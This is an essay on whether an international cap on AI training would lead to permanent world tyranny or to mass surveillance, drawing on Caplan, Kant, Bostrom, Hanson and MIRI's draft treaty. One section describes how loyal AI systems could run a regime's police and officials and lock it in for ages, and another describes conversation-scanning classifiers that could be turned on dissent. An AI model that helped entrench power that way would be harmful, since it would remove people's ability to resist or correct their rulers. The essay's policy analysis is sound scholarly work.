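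Succession was the weak point of the Soviet and Maoist regimes. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers and admitted that Stalin had been a tyrant. Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to fairly normal lives within a few years of Mao's death. By 1985 the Soviet leadership was running out of reliable veterans of the Stalin years, and it chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms got out of control. Caplan thinks leaders like these lost faith in the system mainly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Senior officials were especially likely to see this for themselves.

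A regime could keep its future leaders from comparing their country with freer ones by isolating it, as North Korea and Communist Albania did. But it would then stop learning from other countries, and its neighbours might eventually become strong enough to overthrow it at little risk. Caplan calls this the totalitarian dilemma, and a totalitarian world government would escape it. Its officials would have no freer country to envy, and it could stagnate safely because no other country could overtake it.

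People living under a global tyranny would also have no other country to escape to. The law professor Ilya Somin, writing for the Cato Institute, makes this a central objection to world government, because people now put pressure on bad governments by leaving. Exiles have also published banned books and organised opposition from abroad.

Caplan's reasoning does not require a single government. In *1984*, three totalitarian empires share the world, and their elites cannot see a better system. An agreement run by two superpowers might have the same effect, but only if both became totalitarian and no independent free country remained for comparison.

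The evidence for this argument is thin. Caplan admits that the Soviet collapse and the revolutions in Eastern Europe count as roughly one case. Other explanations of that collapse give more weight to economic failure and to nationalism in the Soviet republics, and a world government could suffer from both. Caplan also thinks secession would threaten a world divided among a few totalitarian states, because a breakaway country might liberalise and make the others look bad. A world government could face the same threat, since any province that seceded would become an outside rival.

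### Caplan's probabilities

Caplan guesses the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and then last at least another 1,000. He also says how his guess would change under various assumptions.

| Assumption | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| None, beyond what he knew in 2008 | 5% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
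| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap, and parents are free to decide how to use it | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |

Caplan's 5 percent estimate covers 1,000 years, though people sometimes quote it as a forecast for the near future. Spread evenly, it comes to about 0.5 percent per century, and Caplan expected world government to emerge only over several centuries.

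Caplan's estimates that depend on the number of countries are more useful for judging an AI authority. Almost all of the 5 percent comes from futures in which countries merge, since he puts the risk at only 0.1 percent if they don't. The lower figure would apply to an authority that left today's countries truly independent. A critic who uses the higher one has to show that the authority would absorb those countries, at least in practice.

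Nick Bostrom, one of the book's editors, suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people better against a totalitarian one than the present system does. Bostrom worried that one country might use a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to subdue the rest. Caplan replied that no country could keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough. He expects any world government to begin democratically, but thinks it might later become totalitarian, and no free country would then be left outside it.

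Caplan repeated his warning on the economics site Econlib (2008), writing that people who turn to world government to prevent catastrophes could help bring about a worse one. In his chapter, however, he concedes that if humanity really is doomed without decisive action, a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil. His argument against an AI authority is therefore only as strong as his view that people usually exaggerate such dangers.

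### Philosophers on a world state

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) describes an early version of the idea that a single power could keep the peace. The poet Dante argued in the early fourteenth century that a monarch who owned the whole earth would have nothing left to want, and so no reason for war. Totalitarian regimes are evidence against this hope. They used much of their violence to change their own subjects, and a ruler of the whole world might want to do that too.

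In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed a permanent federation of European princes. If one prince defied it, the others would attack him together, much as members of MIRI's coalition could use force against a violator. Rousseau thought the plan perfectly rational, but believed that only a revolution could create such a federation. He also thought the federation might do more harm at once than it would prevent for ages.

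Immanuel Kant made the most influential case against a world state in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). He thought that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, and that a government of the whole world would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. He preferred a federation of independent states.

Fang (2024), in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, explains why Kant expected a world state to be worse than a national one. Kant thought that any supreme power tends towards despotism, and he relied on an informed public to resist it. But the affairs of a world state would be too remote from most people's lives to hold their interest. A national ruler who fears war also has to leave people enough freedom to trade and prosper, because the country needs the wealth to defend itself. A world ruler would have no foreign enemies and so would lack this reason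 to allow freedom. On Fang's reading, then, rivals help to prevent a tyranny from forming, whereas for Caplan they undermine one that already exists.

Scholars disagree about what Kant meant. In *Approaching Perpetual Peace*, Kleingeld argues that Kant kept a world federation of states as his ideal. Elsewhere, Kleingeld reads his remarks about despotism as an objection only to creating a world state by force. If that is right, Kant offers little support to critics of an authority that states join voluntarily. John Rawls relied on the usual reading in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), where he predicted that a world government would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire torn by civil wars.

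Kant and Rawls give reasons to expect a world state to be oppressive or weak, but neither shows that a world tyranny would be permanent. A despotism that ends in anarchy or an empire that breaks up in civil war is not permanent. A critic who argues that the tyranny would last has to explain why it would not fall apart as large empires have before.

The political scientist Alexander Wendt takes nearly the opposite view in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003). He argues that the struggle of people and states to be recognised as equals pushes the world towards a common state. He also argues that a world empire that denied some of its subjects this recognition would not last, because they would keep resisting. His argument addresses only whether a tyranny would be permanent, and it assumes that resistance can succeed.

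Daniel Deudney's *Bounding Power* (2007) argues that people are in danger both when nothing restrains states from attacking one another and when one government has too much power over them. Deudney proposes a union whose members restrain each other without giving all power to a central ruler. A global union might face less pressure to centralise than a nation does, because it would have no foreign enemies, which governments have often used to justify large armies, secrecy and emergency powers. The political scientist Mathias Koenig-Archibugi also argues that world government need not bring tyranny.

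The premise about abuse is therefore much more plausible for some institutions than for others. A single executive with its own army would be dangerous. Kant's objections are weaker against a council whose members keep their own armies and can each veto decisions.

### How technology could make a regime last

Caplan doubts that better surveillance alone would have made the totalitarian states much more stable, since they were already very stable while their leaders remained committed. Their problem was hidden sceptics within the ruling party. Brain scans or genetic tests might one day identify such people before they reached high office, drugs might make a population docile, and a cure for ageing might let a dictator rule indefinitely. Caplan accepts that technology can also help people organise resistance, as fax machines and photocopiers did in the Soviet bloc.

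Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make a stronger argument in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). They think artificial general intelligence could make it possible to build an institution that pursued the same goals for millions of years. It would work roughly like this:

1. The founders record their goals in detail. They need not rely on a written constitution, which later officials could reinterpret, because they could also store AI systems that understand the goals and can apply them to new cases.
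2. The institution keeps many copies in different places and uses error correction to repair any damage.
3. AI systems do the work of soldiers, police and officials. They do not grow old, so the institution no longer has to find loyal successors.
4. When the systems meet something new, the institution compares their judgement with that of the stored originals. It can replace any system that has drifted from its goals.

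Each step removes something that has ended regimes. A dictator's soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd and his heirs can stop believing in the cause, but AI systems built to be loyal might do neither. The same methods could preserve a constitution that protected people's rights, so *AGI and Lock-in* is about how long institutions could last, whatever their aims.

The argument depends on two conditions. Developers must be able to make AI that reliably pursues the goals they give it, and the authority must be strong enough to defend itself, perhaps because most of the world's economic and military powers support it from the start. A coalition led by the United States and China could come close to meeting the second condition, so critics have reason to worry about who would control the authority.

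But a working cap would prevent anyone from meeting the first condition. Nobody yet knows how to make very advanced AI reliably do what people want, and while MIRI's ban held, the coalition would not have that technology or be allowed to develop it. Its inspectors and generals would still be people, who can change their minds, leak secrets, retire and die. The risk would rise if the authority exempted itself from the ban, or when somebody worked out how to control such AI.

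Models that already existed when a cap began would stay in use, and a regime might give them some police and office work. They could make the regime more effective without giving it the nearly error-free loyalty that *AGI and Lock-in* describes.

A merely authoritarian regime might depend less on technology to stay in power. Caplan notes that authoritarian governments have been much more durable than totalitarian ones, because many provide tolerable prosperity and can let their people see the outside world. A global authority whose leaders only wanted to keep their jobs and privileges might therefore last a long time without brain scans or robot soldiers. To make it permanent, they would still have to prevent coups, splits and reform from within for as long as anyone was willing to resist.

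### Belrose's and Hanson's versions

In a 2023 debate about pausing AI, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a global pause would probably be impossible to establish. Belrose added that if it were possible, the institutions needed to enforce it would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny too much.

Belrose did not develop the point about tyranny, but referred readers to other contributors, including Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who helped write MIRI's draft), who argued that a very long pause would need a worldwide police state. Belrose's version therefore assumes that enforcing a ban requires a global government. The next part of the essay assumes that a pause would not be international.

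In *AI Pause Regs Look Risky* (2026), Hanson estimates that the cost of using AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year, within a range of threefold to thirtyfold. More countries and companies can therefore afford powerful AI each year, and a regulator controlling AI of a given power would have to watch all of them. It might begin with specialised chips and large data centres, but other computers would soon be good enough. There is also no clear line between AI and other software, so the regulator might end up covering most software and hardware.

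Some proposals would regulate only the most powerful AI at any one time and relax the rules for weaker systems as more powerful ones appear. Hanson thinks that even this would soon require many countries to obey, and so "in effect require a world government".

His figures show how strong the pressure could be. If the cost fell tenfold each year, a task that costs a million dollars today would cost one dollar in six years. The same drop would take about four years at thirtyfold and about twelve and a half at threefold. But Hanson measures the cost of using AI, and a cap on training leaves people free to run existing models. The compute needed to train a model of a given ability has also been falling, by at least threefold a year according to estimates Barnett of MIRI collected. The same pressure would therefore affect a training cap, though perhaps more slowly.

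Hanson does not say in his post that the resulting government would be a tyranny. In *This Time Is Always Different*, he says only that the powers a committee would need for a global pause "seem scary huge". A full argument for lock-in needs both his reasons for expecting a world government and Caplan's reasons for fearing one.

Hanson also accepts that a bad enough problem can justify unreliable and damaging remedies. He doesn't think AI is one, partly because he sees future AIs as humanity's descendants and thinks they will inherit many human values and are unlikely to kill their ancestors. Readers who think extinction is more likely than he does, or who care more about whether humans survive, can agree with everything he says about regulators and still want a cap.

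### Whether a body that counts chips would become a world state

Supporters of a cap answer that a body that counts chips is not a government, because it doesn't levy taxes, run schools or command an army. Some proposals in the 2023 debate were modest. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes David Manheim's proposal for an agency, like the US Food and Drug Administration, that would approve small AI systems quickly and examine new frontier models for danger. Nuclear weapons also offer some encouragement, since only nine countries have them and keeping the number down didn't require a world government.

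Critics reply that a body with a narrow remit would expand beyond it. Caplan argues that a world environmental agency with enough power to do its job would end up running much of its members' domestic policy, because environmental rules affect farming, transport, energy and industry. He also points to the European Union, which grew out of an economic community and which he thought in 2008 was perhaps halfway to being a regional government. Hanson adds that regulatory agencies often expand their scope even when neither technology nor public opinion has changed.

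The history of international bodies is less alarming. European Union members had to ratify each treaty that gave the union more power. They still have their own armies, and Britain left in 2020. The IAEA is almost 70 years old, and each country can still decide whether to accept the wider inspections under its additional protocol. Hanson himself observes that the world has mostly given its global regulators power to scold or nudge, but not to force nations to comply.

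National and international agencies probably behave differently because of who has to agree to their growth. A national agency can gain powers through a vote in one parliament or by interpreting its existing legal powers more broadly, whereas an international agency usually needs permission from the governments it would constrain.

This record does not settle the matter, because an AI authority would face a kind of pressure to expand that the IAEA has never faced. Enriching uranium still takes large, specialised plants, but the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability keeps falling. Each time it fell, the authority's members would have to either widen its reach or let the cap fail. Governments that had already given up years of economic growth for the cap might well choose to widen the authority's reach.

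A treaty could set some limits in advance. It could forbid the authority to monitor any cluster below a certain size, however much algorithms improved, and require a new vote in each member's parliament for every extension of its powers. Scher and colleagues already think that nobody should monitor ordinary consumer computers. But a fixed limit on monitoring may turn a permanent cap into a temporary one. MIRI's draft would restrict research to gain time, but that would extend the authority's power considerably beyond counting chips.

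An authority could inspect every computer in the world and still lack the power to rule over states. If it relied on national police to act on its findings, it could not compel a government that stopped cooperating. National governments could do great harm with such wide monitoring, but the authority would need its own force, or control over something every state needed, to become a tyrant over them.

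### Which designs the argument reaches

The argument depends most on its premises about coercing every state and about technology. If an authority cannot coerce the United States or China, both remain as rivals that it can neither silence nor conquer. A tyranny can also still decay as earlier ones did if no one has AI that can replace human officials and soldiers. The tendency to abuse power matters too, but nearly every government has it, and most abusive governments have not lasted.

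The table applies these tests to the designs for an AI authority.

| Design | Could it coerce the United States and China? | Would independent rivals remain? | Would it give anyone AI that could sustain a regime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional treaty | No | Yes | Perhaps, if examiners let developers train it |
| MIRI agreement | No, because each has a veto | Yes, above all the two powers themselves | Not while the ban holds |
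| Pause Button run by a treaty body | Yes, by shutting down their chips | Yes, with their own armies | Not by design |
| Plan A | Only by each threatening the other's data centres | Yes, at least until about 2040 | Increasingly |
| MAGIC | No | Yes, but without comparable AI | Yes, if its research succeeds |

The argument mostly doesn't apply to the conditional treaty or the MIRI agreement. Under MIRI's draft, permanent tyranny would require both governments to become tyrannical, stay on good terms and suppress every freer country. Smaller states would have more reason to worry, because they would have no vote and the two powers could jointly deny them chips or attack their data centres. Such domination would end if the two powers fell out.

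A treaty body that licensed chips would be harder to dismiss, because countries that depended on AI for their factories, hospitals and armed forces could not easily defy a body that could switch it off. They might still seize the body or make chips that needed no licence, so its power would last only as long as it controlled the supply of chips.

MAGIC has a different weakness: its laboratory would have a legal monopoly. If its research succeeded, whoever controlled the laboratory would have the loyal AI that *AGI and Lock-in* describes, and no legal competitor would have anything similar. Plan A would spread the technology among dozens of companies and two rival governments, which is a much better safeguard. But it also ends with aligned AIs guarding the most dangerous powers of government, so its safety from lock-in depends on whose instructions those AIs follow.

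The argument applies most fully to a cap that one dominant country imposed on everyone else. That country would have its own army, and no foreign government could restrain it. If it exempted its own laboratories from the cap, it might develop the technology to stay in power permanently, even without an international authority.

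## Whether enforcement would grow into mass surveillance

A cap on AI could take away much of people's freedom without creating a permanent tyranny. National police would do most of the enforcing, and they would have to watch more and more people if smaller and smaller computers could break the cap. Matthew Barnett made this argument in 2023, in the same debate in which Belrose warned of global tyranny.

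### From data centres to everyone's computer

Matthew Barnett's target is a ban that lasts for decades. His argument has six steps:

1. Computing gets cheaper. The price of a calculation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945.
2. Methods improve too. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that the compute needed for a given result in computer vision halved about every nine months.
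3. Ever smaller groups can therefore afford to break the ban, so inspectors have to monitor ever smaller groups.
4. Better methods often come from small experiments and published ideas, so governments also have to stop people from exchanging ideas.
5. A country that broke the ban could become immensely rich, so enforcement has to outweigh that temptation everywhere.
6. A ban that lasts more than a few decades therefore needs something like a global police state.

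Making chips scarce would only delay this. If governments raised the price of computing by 1,000 percent and the price then kept halving every two to three years, it would return to its original level in seven to ten years.

Matthew Barnett uses the human brain to show how far costs might fall. On Joseph Carlsmith's median estimate, a brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP/s. Over 30 years, or about 10^9 seconds, that comes to 10^24 FLOP. If a machine could learn as efficiently, one training run at MIRI's limit could produce human-level AI. That much computation cost about $1 million in 2023. But the comparison leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before it learned anything, so a developer might need far more computation. It also doesn't show how soon anyone could match the brain's efficiency.

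He calls his conclusion uncertain. He would accept a police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but in 2023 he did not think one was. He also expects the damage to outlast the ban. East and West Germans had similar political cultures before the Cold War, but decades of communist rule left differences that persisted after reunification.

The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that progress would continue at near its old pace. A ban would slow progress, because companies that could not train better models would have less reason to pay for better methods.

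### How quickly the limit would shrink

MIRI's draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. If methods improve by a factor of g each year, the largest cluster that inspectors can safely ignore after t years is

16 / g^t chips.

If progress is threefold each year, the limit would have to fall from 16 chips to one in about 2.5 years (log 16 / log 3) to offset it. Scher and colleagues say the authority might have to lower the limit to 8 chips, but that would offset less than eight months of progress.

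An H100 costs about as much as a car, so a limit of one chip would bring inspectors into small companies and university departments but few homes. If a gaming computer has a tenth of an H100's capacity and a laptop has a hundredth, the limit would reach gaming computers after 4.6 years and laptops after 6.7. Scher and Thiergart would ideally exempt sites too small for large training runs, but better methods and distributed training make it hard to tell which sites those are.

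The limit might not have to start falling immediately, because MIRI's low thresholds leave some margin, though nobody knows how much. If dangerous AI would take 100 times the compute the rules allow, threefold progress a year would use up that margin in 4.2 years.

The draft already includes some monitoring below 16 chips. Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, so that nobody could secretly assemble a cluster. Scher and colleagues do not propose registering every chip, partly because they expect few to remain outside the clusters that governments have found.

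### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what governments would need if some future invention made mass destruction easy. He imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. In reality a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but nobody knew that before doing the physics. If the easy method had worked and only one person in a million had been willing to use it, those people could have destroyed many cities.

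Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing acts that almost everyone condemns, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People's motives also vary enough that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

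If only a handful of states could do the damage, the world needs global governance strong enough to restrain them. If any individual could do it, the world needs preventive policing, which means catching people before they act. It also needs global governance in that case, because one country that refused to police its citizens would endanger all the others.

This distinction helps show when enforcement might lead to Matthew Barnett's police state. As long as training dangerous AI takes a huge data centre, governments have to restrain only a few states and companies, and they gain little by watching ordinary people. If someone could train it at home, AI would be much more like the easy bomb.

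Bostrom describes a possible policing system in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI programs interpret what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the feed and can question the wearer or send the police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can see them. Bostrom calculates that at $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1 percent of world output.

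The tag is a thought experiment, and its ironic names suggest that Bostrom expects readers to dislike it. He warns that such surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and make people afraid to be unconventional, and that a captured world government might never allow a better alternative. He calls even a system that governments built but kept switched off "turnkey totalitarianism". But a government that waited for clear danger might have only days to build one. He suggests reducing the risk through "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must consent before the system operates and each official sees only what the job requires. He gives no overall verdict on whether the protection would be worth the danger.

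Critics often miss these conditions. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only if one person could kill billions with a biological weapon. That reading is slightly too narrow, because Bostrom makes a similar claim about any easily made weapon of mass destruction. But he doesn't claim that today's technology justifies the tag.

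Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming able to do more harm. In his reply, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has yet to see data showing this trend, and he warns against basing policy on extreme cases. For AI, researchers have data on how quickly the compute needed for a given ability is falling, but much less on how much harm a small group could do with that ability.

Bostrom himself would start with partial measures. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a machine to make it. Similarly, AI chips could be kept in registered data centres and rented out, which works as long as dangerous AI development requires those chips.

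### Chip factories and ordinary computers

Scott Alexander argues in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that Plan A would not lead to mass surveillance. Under the plan, chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with governments and accept inspections. The United States regulates addictive medicines such as Xanax in much the same way, which has led to a lot of paperwork but not a police state. Alexander guesses that chipmaking, now about as regulated as the average American industry, would join the most regulated 5 percent. In January 2026 the US government introduced some similar rules, including identity checks on chipmakers' customers and those customers' own customers, and Alexander thinks hardly anyone noticed.

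Xanax is a good comparison for chip rules as long as AI needs chips that only a few factories can make. But Alexander also mentions cocaine, whose prohibition led to no-knock raids, street searches and drug cartels. Small groups can make and carry cocaine, so police look for it among the public. Chip rules would become more like cocaine rules if people could break them with a few ordinary computers.

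Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would require linking 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, and that no one could do this secretly. Alexander notes that the largest training run over scattered sites so far reached about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, even with specialised AI chips. If the world were on course to make twice as many consumer devices, which would happen in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, governments might limit production with tradable permits or require chips that can't train AI.

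This is reassuring about today's training methods. But if the compute needed to train the same model fell threefold each year, the share of devices needed would drop from 5–10 percent to 0.02–0.04 percent in five years, and to about one device in a million in ten years. Plan A would last about ten years, so whether it could leave laptops alone, as promised, depends on how well it slows the search for better methods.

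Chips that can't train AI would answer the surveillance objection best, because nobody would need to watch their owners. But they might be hard to make secure. In 2021 Nvidia sold graphics cards designed to be slow at mining cryptocurrency, and by the following year miners had found ways around the restriction. Older, unrestricted computers would also stay in use for years.

Plan A's monitoring does spread from data centres to industry. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on LessWrong, quotes a passage in which governments confine AI-run industry to special economic zones, monitor it much as they monitor data centres, and limit the number of robots. The American limit in 2032 is 80 million. Governments can do this without watching people at home, but within a few years they are regulating a large part of the economy as well as chips.

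### Research limits as limits on speech

MIRI proposes to deal with the shrinking limit by slowing the search for better methods. That would spare ordinary computers but restrict free speech, since MIRI's draft would stop people from publishing or teaching prohibited research.

Scher and colleagues cite American nuclear secrecy as a precedent. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which its author had pieced together without access to secret files. A federal judge blocked the article for about six months. The government dropped the case after other people published similar information, which left open whether blocking the article was constitutional.

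The leak did little to help anyone build a hydrogen bomb, because a builder still needed the nuclear material. AI developers similarly need chips, but a leaked AI method could do more damage because a better method reduces how many chips they need.

Encryption is a closer comparison, because it is also software with many ordinary uses. The United States controlled its export as a weapon until 1996, and officials have placed hundreds of secrecy orders on related patents. PGP, a free encryption program released in 1991, still spread around the world. Bostrom regards censorship as "at best a stopgap measure". In his story of the easy bomb, the government closes physics departments, but the expelled students try to guess the secret. Censorship may still be worthwhile if the aim is to gain time.

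Scher and colleagues say penalties may have to be severe. In a footnote, they suggest governments might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. They would also use rewards, which could include help for AI researchers who lost their jobs. An international centre set up in 1994 gave similar help to former Soviet weapons scientists by providing them with peaceful work.

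Scher describes in more detail what researchers might have to accept. Officials could review papers before publication and oversee monitoring software on work computers. Some researchers might have to work in secure rooms without their own phones. Undercover agents could offer researchers illegal work to see who accepted it. Scher warns that governments could misuse these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He thinks whistleblower schemes are much less open to abuse.

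If these measures applied only to the thousands or tens of thousands of people who can advance frontier AI, they would be a serious burden on a profession but not mass surveillance. However, Scher and colleagues estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. If better tools let many of them do useful research, officials would have a reason to watch them too.

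AI that can do research creates a more direct route to mass surveillance. Scher suggests that automated classifiers could check everything people type into AI models on monitored chips, and everything the models produce, for signs of banned research. Companies already scan conversations for other kinds of misuse. Alexander cites a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026 that scanning failed to prevent. OpenAI had banned the killer's account months earlier, and about a dozen of its staff had debated whether to tell the police. Under a research ban, governments would require this kind of scanning and help decide what it looked for. A system that can find discussions of training methods could easily look for political dissent too. It would not need access to anyone's laptop, because the conversations already pass through data centres.

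### Checking chips without reading their data

Inspectors would learn much less about what people do with AI if they could check compliance without seeing the data. Cryptography can in principle prove that a computation followed a rule while keeping its contents secret, but it still takes far too much computing power to use on AI. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*, a report by Ammann and Dalrymple for the think tank IFP, proposes a sealed processor on each AI chip to check the chip's work. It could confirm, for example, that a model had passed a safety test. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, concludes that governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would install special hardware at each site and build a shared data centre, verified by both sides, to run checks without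 revealing either side's data.

Even then, a rival government could learn from inspections how large a developer's models were and roughly how it trained them, without seeing the weights or any user's messages. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), such hardware could report the amount of compute, the data used, the training techniques and where a model is in use. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds the number of weights and the amount of reinforcement learning.

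Baker and colleagues argue that counting compute is less intrusive than tracking algorithms or other resources. An inspector can count operations without knowing what they are for, so privacy-preserving checks are a strong reply to critics of a compute cap. They help much less with a research ban, because a person or a program has to read the code to find a forbidden idea. Friedman adds that governments would still have to trust the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and each other's promises not to use inspections for spying.

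### Years or decades

How far surveillance would have to spread depends mainly on how long the cap lasts and how fast methods improve under it. The table shows how long the limit would take to fall from 16 H100s to smaller machines, assuming no safety margin. The rate of 1.9 comes from Patel and Han's experiments, while 1.3 illustrates what strict research limits might achieve.

| Yearly improvement in methods | One H100 | Gaming computer (a tenth of an H100) | Laptop (a hundredth) |
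|---|---|---|---|
| 60-fold | 8 months | 1.2 years | 1.8 years |
| 3-fold | 2.5 years | 4.6 years | 6.7 years |
| 1.9-fold | 4.3 years | 7.9 years | 11.5 years |
| 1.3-fold | 10.6 years | 19 years | 28 years |

A five-year cap could probably avoid restricting consumer computers unless progress was very fast. If progress was threefold a year and the safety margin was hundredfold, the limit would have to fall only from 16 chips to six or seven. Matthew Barnett's conclusion about a police state does not apply to a cap this short, although governments might extend the cap. Scher and colleagues think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

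The timing of the cap also matters. Bostrom's more recent *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which considers the interests of people alive today, often favours moving quickly to human-level AI and then pausing briefly before using it fully. Governments would not have to enforce such a pause for long, but they would also have to monitor how people ran models, because highly capable ones would already exist.

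Starting early would also leave the police with fewer untracked chips to look for. Peter Barnett of MIRI warns that smuggling and legal sales keep spreading these chips.

A cap lasting 30 years would need very strict limits on research. To keep the cap above one H100 for that long, governments would have to hold improvements in methods to about 10 percent a year, or 28 percent with a hundredfold safety margin. MIRI uses an estimate that methods improve threefold a year, which is an increase of 200 percent.

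## Who would control the authority and when the cap would end

An authority that enforced strict research limits for 30 years would probably outlast the leaders who created it. Even if it never became a global tyranny, powerful members could use it against their rivals, or it could keep the most advanced AI for itself. A cap that governments meant to be temporary could also become permanent. Safeguards exist against each of these dangers, but most would also make the cap weaker or easier to evade.

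### Using the authority against rivals

When others need an international body's permission to act, a veto lets a single member stop them, whereas a veto usually restrains the body itself. Under MIRI's draft, either the United States or China could by itself stop a French company's medium-sized training run, perhaps to protect a competitor at home. Either could also block a sale of chipmaking machines to Japan because of an unrelated trade dispute. Together, they could declare that a country sheltering their dissidents had broken the rules, and demand its chips.

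Risse argues in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights* that AI regulation protects people only if the regulator can enforce its rules, has leading AI developers within its reach, and is committed to human rights even when they are inconvenient. Enforcement without that commitment leads to repression. In Xinjiang, for example, Chinese authorities have used AI to decide which Uyghurs to detain. Risse finds that no major power meets all three conditions. The European Union comes closest on rights but builds little advanced AI. MIRI's draft would give it no vote and would give votes only to China, which Risse faults most on rights, and the United States, which he says also has serious deficits.

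### Spying through weapons inspections in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Most of its inspectors were on loan from national governments. Iraq was hiding material from them, so they relied on intelligence from those governments and began listening to the radio messages of the Iraqi security services hiding it.

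The same Iraqi security services protected Saddam Hussein, so their conversations were valuable to anyone who wanted to overthrow him. In early 1999 The Washington Post reported that American agents had hidden eavesdropping equipment in the inspectors' camera system without telling the UN. American officials said they had worked with the UN commission only to help it find weapons. But in December 1998 the United States and Britain had bombed Iraq for four days, and their targets included security service buildings.

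A year later the Security Council replaced the commission with a new one, whose inspectors worked for the UN. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them any in return. Iraq kept the new inspectors out until November 2002, so the UN had no weapons inspectors there for almost four years. Iraq had obstructed the old commission long before the spying became public, but the reports gave it a much better excuse.

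MIRI's draft reverses Blix's approach by giving the United States and China everything the technical body learns. That helps each catch the other cheating, but also gives both a detailed picture of every other member's AI industry. A treaty could instead let the two powers see full data about each other but only the inspectors' conclusions about everyone else. But their intelligence agencies might then give inspectors fewer tips about hidden sites, which inspectors would struggle to find alone.

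### The Kadi case

In October 2001 a UN Security Council committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of al-Qaeda. Every UN member had to freeze his money, and the European Community did so through its own regulation. Nobody showed Kadi the evidence against him or gave him a hearing.

A European court ruled in 2005 that it could not normally review such a measure, because UN obligations come first. Europe's highest court disagreed in 2008. The Court of Justice of the European Communities' *The Court Annuls the Council Regulation* (2008) explains that the judges claimed power over the European regulation that carried out the Security Council's decision, but not over the Security Council. They found that the regulation violated Kadi's rights to be heard, to have a court review his case and to keep his property. They accepted that a freeze has to come without warning, but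 said the reasons must follow as soon as possible. They left the freeze in place for up to three months so that officials could correct the procedure.

Officials gave Kadi a summary of their reasons and froze his money again. He stayed on the UN list until 2012, and a year later the court found that the European authorities had produced no evidence for the allegations.

The Security Council responded to cases like this by creating an independent Ombudsperson in 2009 to review requests for removal from the list. At first, a single committee member could still keep a name on it. Since 2011, if the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off after 60 days unless the committee unanimously decides to keep it or a member refers the case to the full Council. The UN Security Council's *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024) counts 102 completed cases, of which 71 ended in removal.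 This rate may be high partly because people with strong cases are more likely to apply.

The Ombudsperson's powers are still limited. The office does not review whether the original listing was justified, and it depends on governments for information. In the two cases it completed in the six months before the report, seven states did not reply. The office also lacks full autonomy. In June 2024 the Council renewed its mandate for only 36 months, so it will lapse without another renewal, while a person's listing has no end date.

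An AI authority would make similar decisions, such as refusing chips to a company or banning someone from research. It could follow the European court's compromise by switching off the chips at once, giving its reasons within days and letting judges decide afterwards. But Kadi waited almost seven years for his first victory, and a company without chips could go bankrupt much sooner. A mistaken ruling could also do more harm than wrongly unfreezing a bank account, because a secret laboratory that got its chips back might finish training a dangerous model. Some of the places that most need judicial review would not have it. Risse finds that no region of China has institutions that can really check the Communist Party's authority over digital systems.

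### A monopoly on advanced AI

A cap increases the advantage of anyone it does not bind. If MAGIC trained a model with 10^27 FLOP while everyone else stayed below 10^24, it would have a thousandfold advantage in compute. If it also kept its methods secret and they improved threefold a year while everyone else's stood still, the advantage would be 27,000-fold after three years. Today's leading developers have rivals only months behind, so a laboratory that governments created to keep AI safe could become far more powerful than any company is now.

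Exempting military projects would have a similar effect, and nuclear weapons show how long such an exemption can last. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five countries keep their weapons in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament, and all five still have them.

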